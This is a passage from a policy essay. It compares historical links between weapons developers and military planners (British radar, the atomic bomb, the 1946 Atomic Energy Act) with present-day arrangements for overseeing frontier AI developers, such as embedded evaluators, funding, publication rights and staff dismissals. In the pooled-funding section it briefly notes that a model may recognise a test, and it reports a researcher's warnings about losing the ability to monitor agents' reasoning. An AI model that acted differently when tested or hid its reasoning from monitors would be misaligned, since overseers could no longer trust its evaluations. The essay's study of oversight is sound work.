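2. Measure the angle θ between that line and the bomber's course.
3. Send the fighter off at the same angle to the line, on the same side as the bomber's course.

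The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides. If the aircraft fly at the same speed, they meet after each has flown

d / (2 cos θ)

If the aircraft are 40 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 40 miles before they meet. A faster fighter arrives early and can wait. If the bomber turns, the controller draws a new triangle. Pilots called the angle the "Tizzy angle".

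The officers learned from these exercises how accurate and frequent radar reports would need to be, and they could train controllers before most of the stations existed. According to Purbeck Radar, the results also convinced Tizard that fighters could effectively intercept mass raids by day.

The scientists learned that detecting an aircraft was only a small part of the job. A station that detected a bomber 60 miles away, approaching at 180 miles per hour, would give 20 minutes' warning. If four people in the reporting chain each took two minutes, only 12 minutes would remain for the fighters to take off, climb and find the enemy.

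Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* describes how Watson-Watt set up a group at Bawdsey in 1937 to work on this problem with the RAF. An early machine for passing on results was so unreliable that the team replaced it with the telephone. The group also developed the "filter room", where staff compared and assessed raw reports from several stations before sending them to the fighter controllers. Without this step, if two stations reported one raid in different places, a controller might send fighters to both.

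The RAF also saw its new equipment fail. IET Archives' *80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015) calls the first attempt to demonstrate radar's use for interception, in 1936, "almost disastrous". That was four years before the Battle of Britain, so there was time to improve both the stations and the way the RAF used them, whereas the submarine captains discovered the Mark 14's faults in combat.

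Dowding, as well as the committee, linked weapons developers to planners. He had backed the first radar experiments, and in July 1936 he left his research post to lead the new Fighter Command, where he had to plan a battle around the results. The committee nearly collapsed that summer when two members resigned over a dispute with Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, about which weapons should have priority. The air minister soon re-formed it without Lindemann.

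### How much the link explains

Other causes contributed to the RAF's success in 1940. It had new fighters, it fought near its own airfields, and the Luftwaffe made serious mistakes. The scientists also built on an existing air defence system. By the end of the First World War, London's defenders had observers, telephone lines and a central room where staff plotted raids on a map, and the RAF kept much of this organisation. Radar became useful so quickly partly because its reports could go into a system that officers already understood.

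Close contact did not prevent every mistake. Watson-Watt predicted in early 1936 that successful radar would drive attackers to fly at night or in cloud, and his team began work on a set small enough to fit in a fighter. The set did not work well until 1941, after months of night bombing. According to a Physics World review of a book on the history of radar, close cooperation between scientists and officers set Britain apart from other countries, yet neither group foresaw the need for radar coverage inland.

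Bomber Command is a useful comparison because it belonged to the same air force in the same years. Tizard also chaired a committee on air offence, but it had much less influence on the bomber force. The RAF concentrated its scientific effort on interception and held no equivalent of the Biggin Hill exercises for bombing. A government study in August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. Part of the difference was priority, since the government had good reason to work on defence first, but the officers also did not take up the committee's work.

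#### Germany's radar

Germany also had good radar. Its Freya set was smaller and easier to move than a Chain Home station and could detect smaller targets, but only eight were working when the war began. The German navy had sponsored much of the early development, and the Luftwaffe had no national system for combining radar reports and using them to direct fighters.

On 18 December 1939, a German Freya radar detected British bombers about 70 miles from the German coast. The warning passed slowly between the navy and the Luftwaffe, and most of the fighters attacked only after the bombers had flown over the port of Wilhelmshaven. The Germans still destroyed 12 of the 22 bombers, which had no fighter escort and were easy to see in the clear weather. Better coordination would probably have brought the fighters into action sooner, but the Germans did not need it to win that day.

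Strategy accounts for much of the difference between the two countries. The Luftwaffe expected to attack, so it had less reason than the RAF to organise radar for defence. Once British night raids became a problem, it built a network of radar stations and controllers that guided fighters to individual bombers. The delay suggests that military services learn to use a new technology when they need it, and that Britain's planners benefited from recognising their need early.

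### The atomic bomb and the planners who did not know

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had close links to a very small number of officials. Its head, General Leslie Groves, reported to a Military Policy Committee set up in September 1942. Surf Wiki's *Military Policy Committee* explains that the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff were too busy to supervise the project themselves. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed a committee of seven or nine. Groves preferred three because he could keep that many people well informed.

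The project also worked closely with the airmen who would drop the bomb. By the end of 1944 it had a list of possible targets, and a bomber squadron was training for the mission in modified B-29s. In early 1945 Groves formed a Target Committee that included the scientists William Penney and John von Neumann, who worked on the size of the explosion and the likely damage. The Nuclear Museum lists six uses that officials considered, including supporting the invasion of Japan.

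Most of the people planning that invasion knew nothing about the bomb. They worked in the Operations Division, the Army's main planning staff in Washington, and on joint committees with the Navy. *Case History*, a chapter of an official history of the division (Cline, 1951), reports that only its three chief officers learned anything of the project and that planning went on "virtually as if the atomic bomb did not exist".

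The secrecy had some odd results. In April 1945 an officer from the project asked the division for a code word for an overseas operation, and the colonel who assigned it did not know what it was for. In July the planners obtained approval for an artificial harbour for the landing near Tokyo, with priority over every military programme except "MANHATTAN". They could not find out what Manhattan was and doubted that it mattered more than their harbour. One officer was ordered to stop asking. A brigadier general who suggested that the Army might look into atomic energy was investigated.

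#### What the secrecy protected

Secrecy made it harder for Germany or Japan to learn of the project and prepare for the bomb. It also preserved the surprise, which mattered to Stimson because he wanted to give Japan's leaders "a tremendous shock". In a study of the decision to use the bomb, the U.S. Army (1957) adds that nobody could be certain until March 1945 that the bomb would be ready for testing in July. Planners who had counted on it earlier might have prepared too little for a long war.

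The secrecy did not keep the Soviet Union from learning about the project. When Harry Truman became president, Joseph Stalin already knew more about the bomb through his spies than Truman did, according to a book review in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Stimson fully briefed Truman on 25 April 1945, 13 days after Truman took office.

#### What it cost

The invasion planners expected to land on the island of Kyushu on 1 November 1945 and near Tokyo on 1 March 1946, and used 15 November 1946 as the date for the end of organised resistance. Japan surrendered 15 months before that. According to Cline, the planners started urgent work on an early surrender only on 20 July, after hints from officers at the Potsdam Conference. On 9 August, the day of the second atomic attack, the Army still had no approved surrender document, surrender proclamation or general order for the Japanese forces. Staff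 finished most of the papers by 13 August.

A lack of information about the bomb explains only part of this delay. Intelligence reports had indicated that Japan might surrender at any time if the Allies offered acceptable terms, and the planners could have prepared for that without knowing about the bomb. General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters had drafted an occupation plan by July, so the armed forces were at least partly prepared.

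The invasion preparations would probably have continued even if everyone had known about the bomb. All those at President Truman's 18 June meeting with his military chiefs knew about it, and Truman still approved the Kyushu invasion. Teaching American History's *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House* records General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, comparing the situation with the one before the Normandy landings. According to the U.S. Army, Admiral William Leahy told Truman that the bomb would never go off. Reliable plans had to cover both a bomb that worked and one that did not, but because of the secrecy, only a few people could prepare for one that worked.

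The scientists lacked information too. In June 1945 Robert Oppenheimer and three other physicists advised Stimson's committee that there was no acceptable alternative to direct military use of the bomb. Oppenheimer later said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation." The physicists did not know whether an invasion was unavoidable or whether Japan might surrender for other reasons. Officials had asked them for a judgement that depended on information from planners, most of whom did not know that the bomb existed.

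### The links that Congress wrote into law

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts how Congress rejected a first bill, which the Army had helped draft, because critics thought it gave the armed forces too much power. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* instead gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Military planners now depended on the Commission for their most powerful weapon, and the Act created a permanent channel between the two.

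Section 2(c) of the Act created a Military Liaison Committee of representatives from the War and Navy departments. "The Commission shall keep the Committee fully informed of all such matters before it," the section provides, referring to military applications. The channel had several strong features:

- The committee itself decided which matters related to military applications, so the Commission could not withhold something by calling it civilian.
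- The duty covered the development, manufacture, use and storage of bombs.
- Information had to pass both ways, because the committee had to keep the Commission fully informed of the armed forces' atomic work.
- If the committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the secretary of war or the navy. A secretary who agreed could refer it to the president, whose decision was final.

Section 15(b) gave Congress its own source of information by requiring the Commission to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed" about its activities. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from one party in either group. It could summon witnesses, demand documents and hire its own experts. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* notes that some have called it one of the most powerful committees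 in the history of Congress.

#### How little passed through them

In its first report, the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) acknowledged its duty by quoting section 15 and promised to brief the joint committee orally and in writing. But two years later the committee still lacked a basic fact about American defence, the number of atomic bombs in the stockpile. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's main author, had sat on the committee since its creation and had just become its chairman. "I do not myself know how many bombs we possess," he said in a speech in January 1949, which the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces in part. He said only the atomic energy commissioners, high-ranking officers and a few others knew.

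The historian David Rosenberg, who reconstructed the early stockpile from documents released decades later, found that secrecy also kept its size from many of the war planners below those high-ranking officers. In early 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Rosenberg also counted only 23 operational B-29s able to carry an atomic bomb at the end of 1946, half the number at the end of the war.

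The planners had developed their ideas without these limits. In September 1945, Army Air Forces planners completed what the Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes as the first systematic estimate of how many bombs the country should have. It gave 123 as the minimum and 466 as the best number. Groves thought this was too many, since a bomb could put a city out of action without destroying all of it. His reply is a small example of how planners benefit when developers can correct their assumptions. In early 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had their planners consult Groves about a proposed United Nations commission on atomic energy. Both exchanges happened before the Act, so planners could sometimes get useful advice without a statutory channel.

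Early war plans remained vague. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* reports that one of them, code-named Pincher, had no detailed analysis of targets, and that planners could do little more than "talk in generalities". More information about the stockpile would have helped them, but they still would not have known what the president wanted. In 1948 the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, asked who could order an atomic attack, and in what circumstances. A book extract on Truman and the bomb, published by CrimeReads, describes how his questions exposed the lack of any official policy.

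The joint committee also struggled to enforce its rights. In 1951 its members were preparing another request for the numbers, types and locations of American nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books. Marshall, by then secretary of defense, had refused an earlier request on security grounds. The statute required the Atomic Energy Commission to inform the committee, but the armed forces now held much of the information the members wanted.

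The Act still helped the planners and legislators, because they could cite a legal right when they asked for information. But "fully informed" did not specify that a named planner should receive the number of usable bombs every month. The Commission and the armed forces decided in practice who needed to know, and they were cautious. Section 2(c) also did not require the Military Liaison Committee to pass the figures it received to the officers writing the plans.

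### The cases side by side

The table puts these cases together with those in which planners and weapons bureaus worked largely apart.

| Case | Channel | Stage | What passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany before 1914 | Memoranda, with the Kaiser as referee | Budgets and mobilisation plans | Requests for troops, guns and shells | The staff got heavy guns but not its three new corps |
| US Army, 1917–18 | Staff requests to supply bureaus | After the country entered the war | Incompatible figures | Bureaus bid against each other and supply jammed |
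| Luftwaffe heavy bomber | A common superior | Design | Firm requirements from planners; warnings from engineers had little effect | An unreliable bomber that had to dive |
| Mark 14 torpedo | Letters and combat reports | After delivery | Complaints, and the Bureau's own test results | Almost eight months of war before the Bureau accepted the depth error |
| British fighter control | Tizard Committee and joint exercises | From before the first radar trial | Needs, results and failures, in both directions | A working daytime system by 1940, weak at night |
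| German radar, 1939 | Limited contact between navy and Luftwaffe | Mainly after the sets existed | Warnings, slowly | Good equipment but late interception |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Military Policy Committee and Target Committee | Development, for a few people | Progress reports and advice on targets | Bomb and aircraft ready together; surrender papers late |
| Atomic stockpile, late 1940s | Two channels required by statute | Every stage, on paper | Little about numbers to many planners or to Congress | Vague war plans |

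British fighter control is the only clear success for a broad link, so the table cannot show how often such links work. Successes and failures both become famous, and historians study radar partly because Britain won the battle. Nobody has counted the routine links that made little difference or the separate bureaus that produced good weapons without such links.

Comparisons within one organisation are more reliable, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Fighter Command made better early use of scientists than Bomber Command. The airmen who worked with the Manhattan Project were ready for the bomb, while most of the invasion planners were not. The American navy fixed its torpedo much faster once submariners and the Bureau tested it at the same time. In each case, closer contact between users and developers went with better results, although the tasks differed in difficulty and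 priority.

### Testing the comparison with AI

#### Private companies

The main developers in these cases all belonged to the state or worked under contract to it. Private firms made much of the equipment for Chain Home, but the government was their customer and owned the results. When a dispute lasted too long, someone such as Admiral King could usually settle it. OpenAI and a government task force have no common superior, and a company's leaders owe duties to its investors or its founding mission as well as to the law.

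An agreement with a private company therefore cannot simply copy the 1946 Act's route to the president. A statute could replace part of that route by letting officials demand an answer and a court enforce the demand. A state AI project would give planners and developers a common superior, but state ownership does not guarantee that information will reach planners. Although the government owned every bomb in the stockpile, many of its planners did not know how many there were.

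#### Planners who may want restraint

The RAF and the radar scientists both wanted better radar. Watson-Watt gained money and influence by telling officers what he had found, and even a bad demonstration led to more work. An AI developer, however, can lose by reporting a dangerous ability, and this difference is the most serious weakness in using the radar case to support voluntary cooperation.

The Tizard Committee is a better guide when company and government interests coincide, as they do in preparing hospitals and banks for cyberattacks. Developers have less reason to disclose voluntarily that their models are speeding up AI research, especially if planners might respond by recommending a pause. The atomic cases are a better guide to that kind of information, because they involved officials who thought that telling others would endanger their own aims.

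Those cases suggest that a reporting duty should specify which facts must be reported and to whom. A duty to keep planners "fully informed" about frontier AI would invite the same arguments as the 1946 Act. Requiring monthly reports to named officials on new training runs, the computing power in use and serious failures of monitoring would leave less to argue about, though the list would need regular revision.

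#### Speed

Britain had more than five years between the Daventry trial and the Battle of Britain, but AI developers now release important new models every few months. Reports every January and July, like those the Atomic Energy Commission sent to Congress, would miss much of what happens at a frontier developer, and so would a slow committee modelled on Tizard's.

The Biggin Hill method suits a fast-moving technology better because the RAF did not wait for the finished equipment. It assumed radar would provide certain information and practised using it. An AI planning body could ask development teams what the next model could plausibly do, then run an exercise with the agencies that would have to respond. If the exercise assumed a model that found software flaws ten times faster than today's, officials could learn whether hospitals could install patches at anything like that rate. They could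 do this before training finished and without the developer handing over a checkpoint.

This method would be harder to apply to frontier models than it was to radar. Radar had one main task, and officers could measure whether it detected a bomber and how accurately. A frontier model can do thousands of things, some of which surprise its developers. Exercises would have to cover several possibilities, and planners would need to compare their assumptions with test results as they came in. The RAF had to do the same after the poor demonstration of 1936.

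#### Secrecy

Secrecy limited what users or planners knew about the magnetic exploder, the bomb and the stockpile. In each case, officials had real enemies to worry about, as AI developers do now, and such threats make it tempting to restrict reports to a few senior people.

But senior people rarely write the detailed plans. Marshall and Stimson knew about the bomb, while the staff responsible for Japan's surrender had no approved documents. A few cleared planners could have started sooner if they had been allowed to turn what they learned into instructions for colleagues who did not need to know the secrets. The same arrangement could work for AI. A planner who knew that a model with strong cyber capabilities was two months away could tell hospitals to speed up their security fixes without naming the company or describing how the model worked.

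## Whether working closely with developers weakens oversight

Working closely did little harm to the officers and scientists who built Britain's fighter control, because they wanted the same thing. But an overseer must sometimes report what a company would rather keep quiet. Someone who depends on that company for access, information, pay or a next job may gradually come to see risk as the company does, even without bribery or lying. An evaluator who drops a complaint after an engineer explains the system may be unable to tell whether they learned something or gave in.

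Defenders of close contact reply that distance leaves an overseer ignorant. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring because a METR staff member worked inside the company. These defenders would keep the close contact but make overseers less dependent on the developer, for example by capping how long an evaluator stays or having someone other than the developer pay.

Critics of close ties expect overseers to know about a danger but fail to press the point, while critics of distance expect them never to learn of it. Official inquiries into American nuclear plants, banks and aircraft found both failures.

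### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Federal rules require a plant's owner to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. The rules also forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors watch tests and repairs and read the plant's internal problem reports. They can't close a reactor themselves, but the NRC can. The NRC limits inspectors to seven years at one site to keep them independent.

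The programme's best-known failure came at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the pressurised cooling water. That September, an NRC task force reported that the agency had failed to put together information it already had. Inspectors knew that filters in the reactor building had been clogging with rust since 1999, but did not connect this with the lid.

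NRC headquarters made the more troubling decision. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by 31 December, then let it run until 16 February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they did this largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The clearest sign of capture therefore came from officials far from the plant. The resident inspectors' problem seems to have been more a lack of expertise in corrosion than an unwillingness to speak up.

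Afterwards the NRC kept the resident programme, ordered closer inspections of reactor lids at similar plants, and trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion. One failure can't show how many problems residents have caught, but the inquiries gave no reason to think more distant inspectors would have done better.

### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks and kept teams of examiners working closely with them. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's team interviewed staff and found that examiners had deferred too much to the banks. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one employee said. Examiners didn't want to lose the cooperation they needed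 to get information from the banks, and they were afraid to contradict their own superiors.

Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up and encouraging them to do so. The New York Fed hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its Goldman Sachs team in late 2011 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. In some of them, her colleagues discussed a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares temporarily, which made Santander look better capitalised. A senior supervisor called the deal "legal but shady". The team questioned Goldman's executives about it, but gently. Afterwards one examiner suggested reassuring Goldman so that it would keep disclosing such things.

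The New York Fed dismissed Segarra in May 2012, after seven months. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected this and said it based dismissals only on performance. The courts dismissed her lawsuit because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so they never decided whose account was right.

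These examiners had the information and failed to press the point, as critics of closeness would expect. But the recordings also lend a little support to the case for closeness, because a team with no regular contact might not have heard about the Santander deal until much later. After journalists published excerpts in September 2014, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on regulatory capture. A Federal Reserve Board committee in Washington had meanwhile taken over directing much of large-bank supervision, so decisions were made further from the banks even though examiners stayed near them.

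### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets employees of the manufacturer do some of the certification work. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported to it. From 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 45 FAA officials oversaw a Boeing unit of roughly 1,500 people.

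Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because one faulty sensor misreported the angle of flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew of the result, and none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39% reported possible undue pressure.

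An international panel of aviation regulators had already found in 2019 that the FAA did not adequately understand MCAS. So both failures happened at once, because the people who knew about the danger worked for Boeing and the FAA was too removed from the work to find out for itself.

A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each person who does this work and forbids manufacturers to interfere with them. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganised unit left less room for interference, but that the company could still retaliate through salaries and the order in which it furloughed staff. That risk is hard to remove while the company remains their employer.

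The closest equivalent in AI to Boeing's unit is a developer's own safety team, whose members are also company employees. METR and Apollo are more independent of developers than that unit was of Boeing, but they lack the NRC's legal powers.

### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation, either direct payment or free use of its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some decline it and that no payment depends on the results. That rules out the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator who hopes for a second contract may still worry about how the company will react to the first report.

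METR did not charge for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to CNBC (2026), it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than five times its contributions for all of 2024. Donations of that size mean it does not need a developer's money, but it still needs access to developers' models. METR has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

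Anthropic pays its embedded evaluators directly. In mid-September, two months before OpenAI signed its agreements, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside the company. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, so an unfavourable safety report could put more than one contract at risk. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either company's press release. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

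Apollo became a for-profit public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it had raised money from investors and set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies that lead in building or using them. A developer that Apollo reports on could therefore also be a promising customer. As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put its mission first. A second seat will be reserved on the same terms if the board grows to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first. He told NPR that the AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. Goodfire may be the hardest to buy, since Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

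| Overseers | Employer | Main source of money | Who could end their access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | NRC | Compulsory fees from the nuclear industry | NRC |
| New York Fed examiners | New York Fed | The Federal Reserve's own income | New York Fed |
| Boeing's certification unit | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |
| METR at OpenAI | METR | Donations | OpenAI |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Investors, customers and donations | OpenAI |
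| Faculty at Anthropic | Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Nuclear companies ultimately pay for most of the NRC's work, but no plant owner can choose its inspectors or stop paying because of an unwelcome report. Where the money comes from seems to matter less than whether the company can withhold it.

### Who controls redactions and access

OpenAI's older contracts gave it wide control over publication. Excerpts it published in November 2025 require assessors to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing. They also treat the agreement's terms and anything an unreleased model produces as confidential, so an assessor who thought the terms unfair needed OpenAI's permission to say so publicly. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review is more worrying, because a company and its evaluator often disagree about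 what a result means.

Apollo's agreement a year later is clearly better. Besides limiting what OpenAI can redact, it lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these "meta-transparency" rights as essential.

In many cases, OpenAI can also approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whereas a nuclear plant has no such veto over its inspectors.

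A company can weaken an arrangement without ending it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release but got four. It disclosed this under a voluntary standard for evaluators, which says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

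### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures."

The researchers gave a different account on 8 October. Korbak, METR's former contact at the company, wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents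 think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

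OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also promised to go ahead with outside assessors, and did so the following month.

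Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published evidence who is right, because the company has not said what information the three allegedly mishandled. A developer must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, but the dismissals can make former colleagues more careful whether or not they were justified. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that some were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones.

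OpenAI (2026) had published a policy in January 2026 that protects employees' right to raise concerns about safety, the law or company rules. But the dispute was about what staff may tell an outside evaluator, and legal protection for that is also weak. Federal rules forbid nuclear companies from punishing workers for giving safety information to the NRC. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but METR is neither. Legislators could extend the protection to conversations with recognised evaluators, except where they reveal trade secrets unrelated to safety.

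### The removal of Collin Burns

Officials could avoid some of these ties by refusing to hire people from the industry, but CAISI's experience in April 2026 suggests they would lose experienced candidates. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the post. He was out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the administration.

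The department described it more mildly. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that officials selected someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process, and thanked him for his willingness to serve. They chose Chris Fall, a well-qualified scientist who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, and the administration did not say why.

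The concern about Burns as director was reasonable, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models and selling his shares would not have ended any friendships there. Staying out of decisions about all his former employers would have kept him away from a large part of the centre's work, since he had worked for two of the five developers with CAISI agreements. A rule limited to Anthropic, his most recent employer, would have been more practical.

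Burns had already given up his financial interest, as an ethics officer would normally ask, and lost the job anyway. The next researcher the government approaches may not take that risk. The field is also small. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

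The White House reportedly objected to one company it was fighting with, rather than to industry capture in general. Testers can also come to depend on politicians. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), critics of the centre's informal reporting to the White House worry that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others in the article think the closer tie could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

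### Remedies

#### Rotation

The NRC's seven-year limit is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that it prevents capture, and Beim's witness saw capture begin within three weeks. Oversight teams can also lose knowledge when staff rotate. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its investment office. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed examiners had noticed risks in that office and planned to examine it, but never did. A reorganisation in 2011 then moved people away, and the team lost what they knew.

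Apollo's team will stay at OpenAI for only four months, so a limit on the length of stays is hardly needed yet. A longer programme could replace half of a team at a time, which would bring in new people while keeping some who remember the previous year's complaints.

#### Pooled funding

This remedy has the best evidence. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

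The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much the money alone mattered. It is also easier to repeat a measurement on a chimney than on a model that may recognise a test. Still, the experiment suggests that someone other than the company must choose the auditor, a detail many proposals leave out. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends nonprofit auditors that get money from companies, governments and donors, don't depend on any one funder, and have no company representatives on their boards. That would protect an auditor's income, but a developer that could pick from several such auditors might still choose the most lenient.

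Licensing evaluators leaves the same gap unless the law also covers how they are selected. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, wants governments to license "independent verification organizations" that would test whether companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte included the idea in a federal bill in July 2026, and California's governor signed two related bills in September.

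#### Publication rights

No comparable experiment supports publication rights, but there are useful examples. The New York Fed kept Beim's report internal, and the public saw it only in 2011, when the commission investigating the financial crisis released it. SecureBio's disclosure, by contrast, lets anyone see that its evaluation of Astra took a fifth of the recommended minimum time. Publication rights do a developer little harm if it can still protect real secrets, and they work even when the evaluator is friendly with the company, because readers can judge the conditions of the evaluation. But an evaluator who wants to be invited back may choose not to use them.

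#### Bars on later employment

Since 2004, American law has made senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their post before taking a job with a bank they supervised. The rule followed a Senate investigation of Riggs Bank, which had hired the official who once led its examinations. Evidence that such moves make regulators lenient is thin. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. Lucca worked at the New York Fed, which had some interest in that answer, but the result makes sense if strict rules make people who understand them more valuable.

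Government AI staff do move to the companies. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on emerging technology, took a job at OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced his advice. A long ban on joining any developer would discourage the specialists CAISI needs. A one-year ban on joining a company they had personally assessed would do less damage. OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors already include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

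#### A direct line to government

The 737 MAX case strongly supports letting evaluators report directly to government officials, because the employees who knew about the simulator test worked under Boeing's managers and the FAA never heard about it. An evaluator with direct access to an official can report a fault without the company's approval, and a developer that knows this has more reason to fix the fault first.

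But the NRC's resident inspectors had a direct line to headquarters, which still let Davis-Besse run for another six weeks. Segarra worked for the regulator itself. Reporting to a single office works only if that office is willing to hear bad news. Evaluators' contracts could name a second recipient, such as a congressional committee with cleared staff, to receive the same finding on the same day.

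## Whether government can act on what it learns

An official who wants to hear bad news about a frontier model may still be unable to act on the news. Specialists first have to judge whether the finding is correct and how serious it is. Someone then has to clear it for sharing, get it to the people who write the plans, and get a decision from someone with the power to act. Boeing's simulator result on the 737 MAX never reached the FAA. The NRC had the facts about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant but failed to connect them, and then let the plant keep running.

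### Who tests, plans and compels in Washington

In the United States, different agencies handle different parts of this work. Several were new to it in June 2026, when President Trump issued the executive order on frontier models and the security memorandum NSPM-11. The table relies mainly on Horizon's guide to the two documents.

| Body | Testing | Planning | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
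| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Evaluates models under voluntary agreements, including for cyber and biological risks | No task in either document | Nothing |
| NSA, in the Department of War | Helps write the classified cyber benchmark and decides which models are covered | Co-leads a strategy on AI risk for the national security agencies | Nothing from developers |
| Treasury | Co-leads the benchmark | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws | Nothing from developers under the June order |
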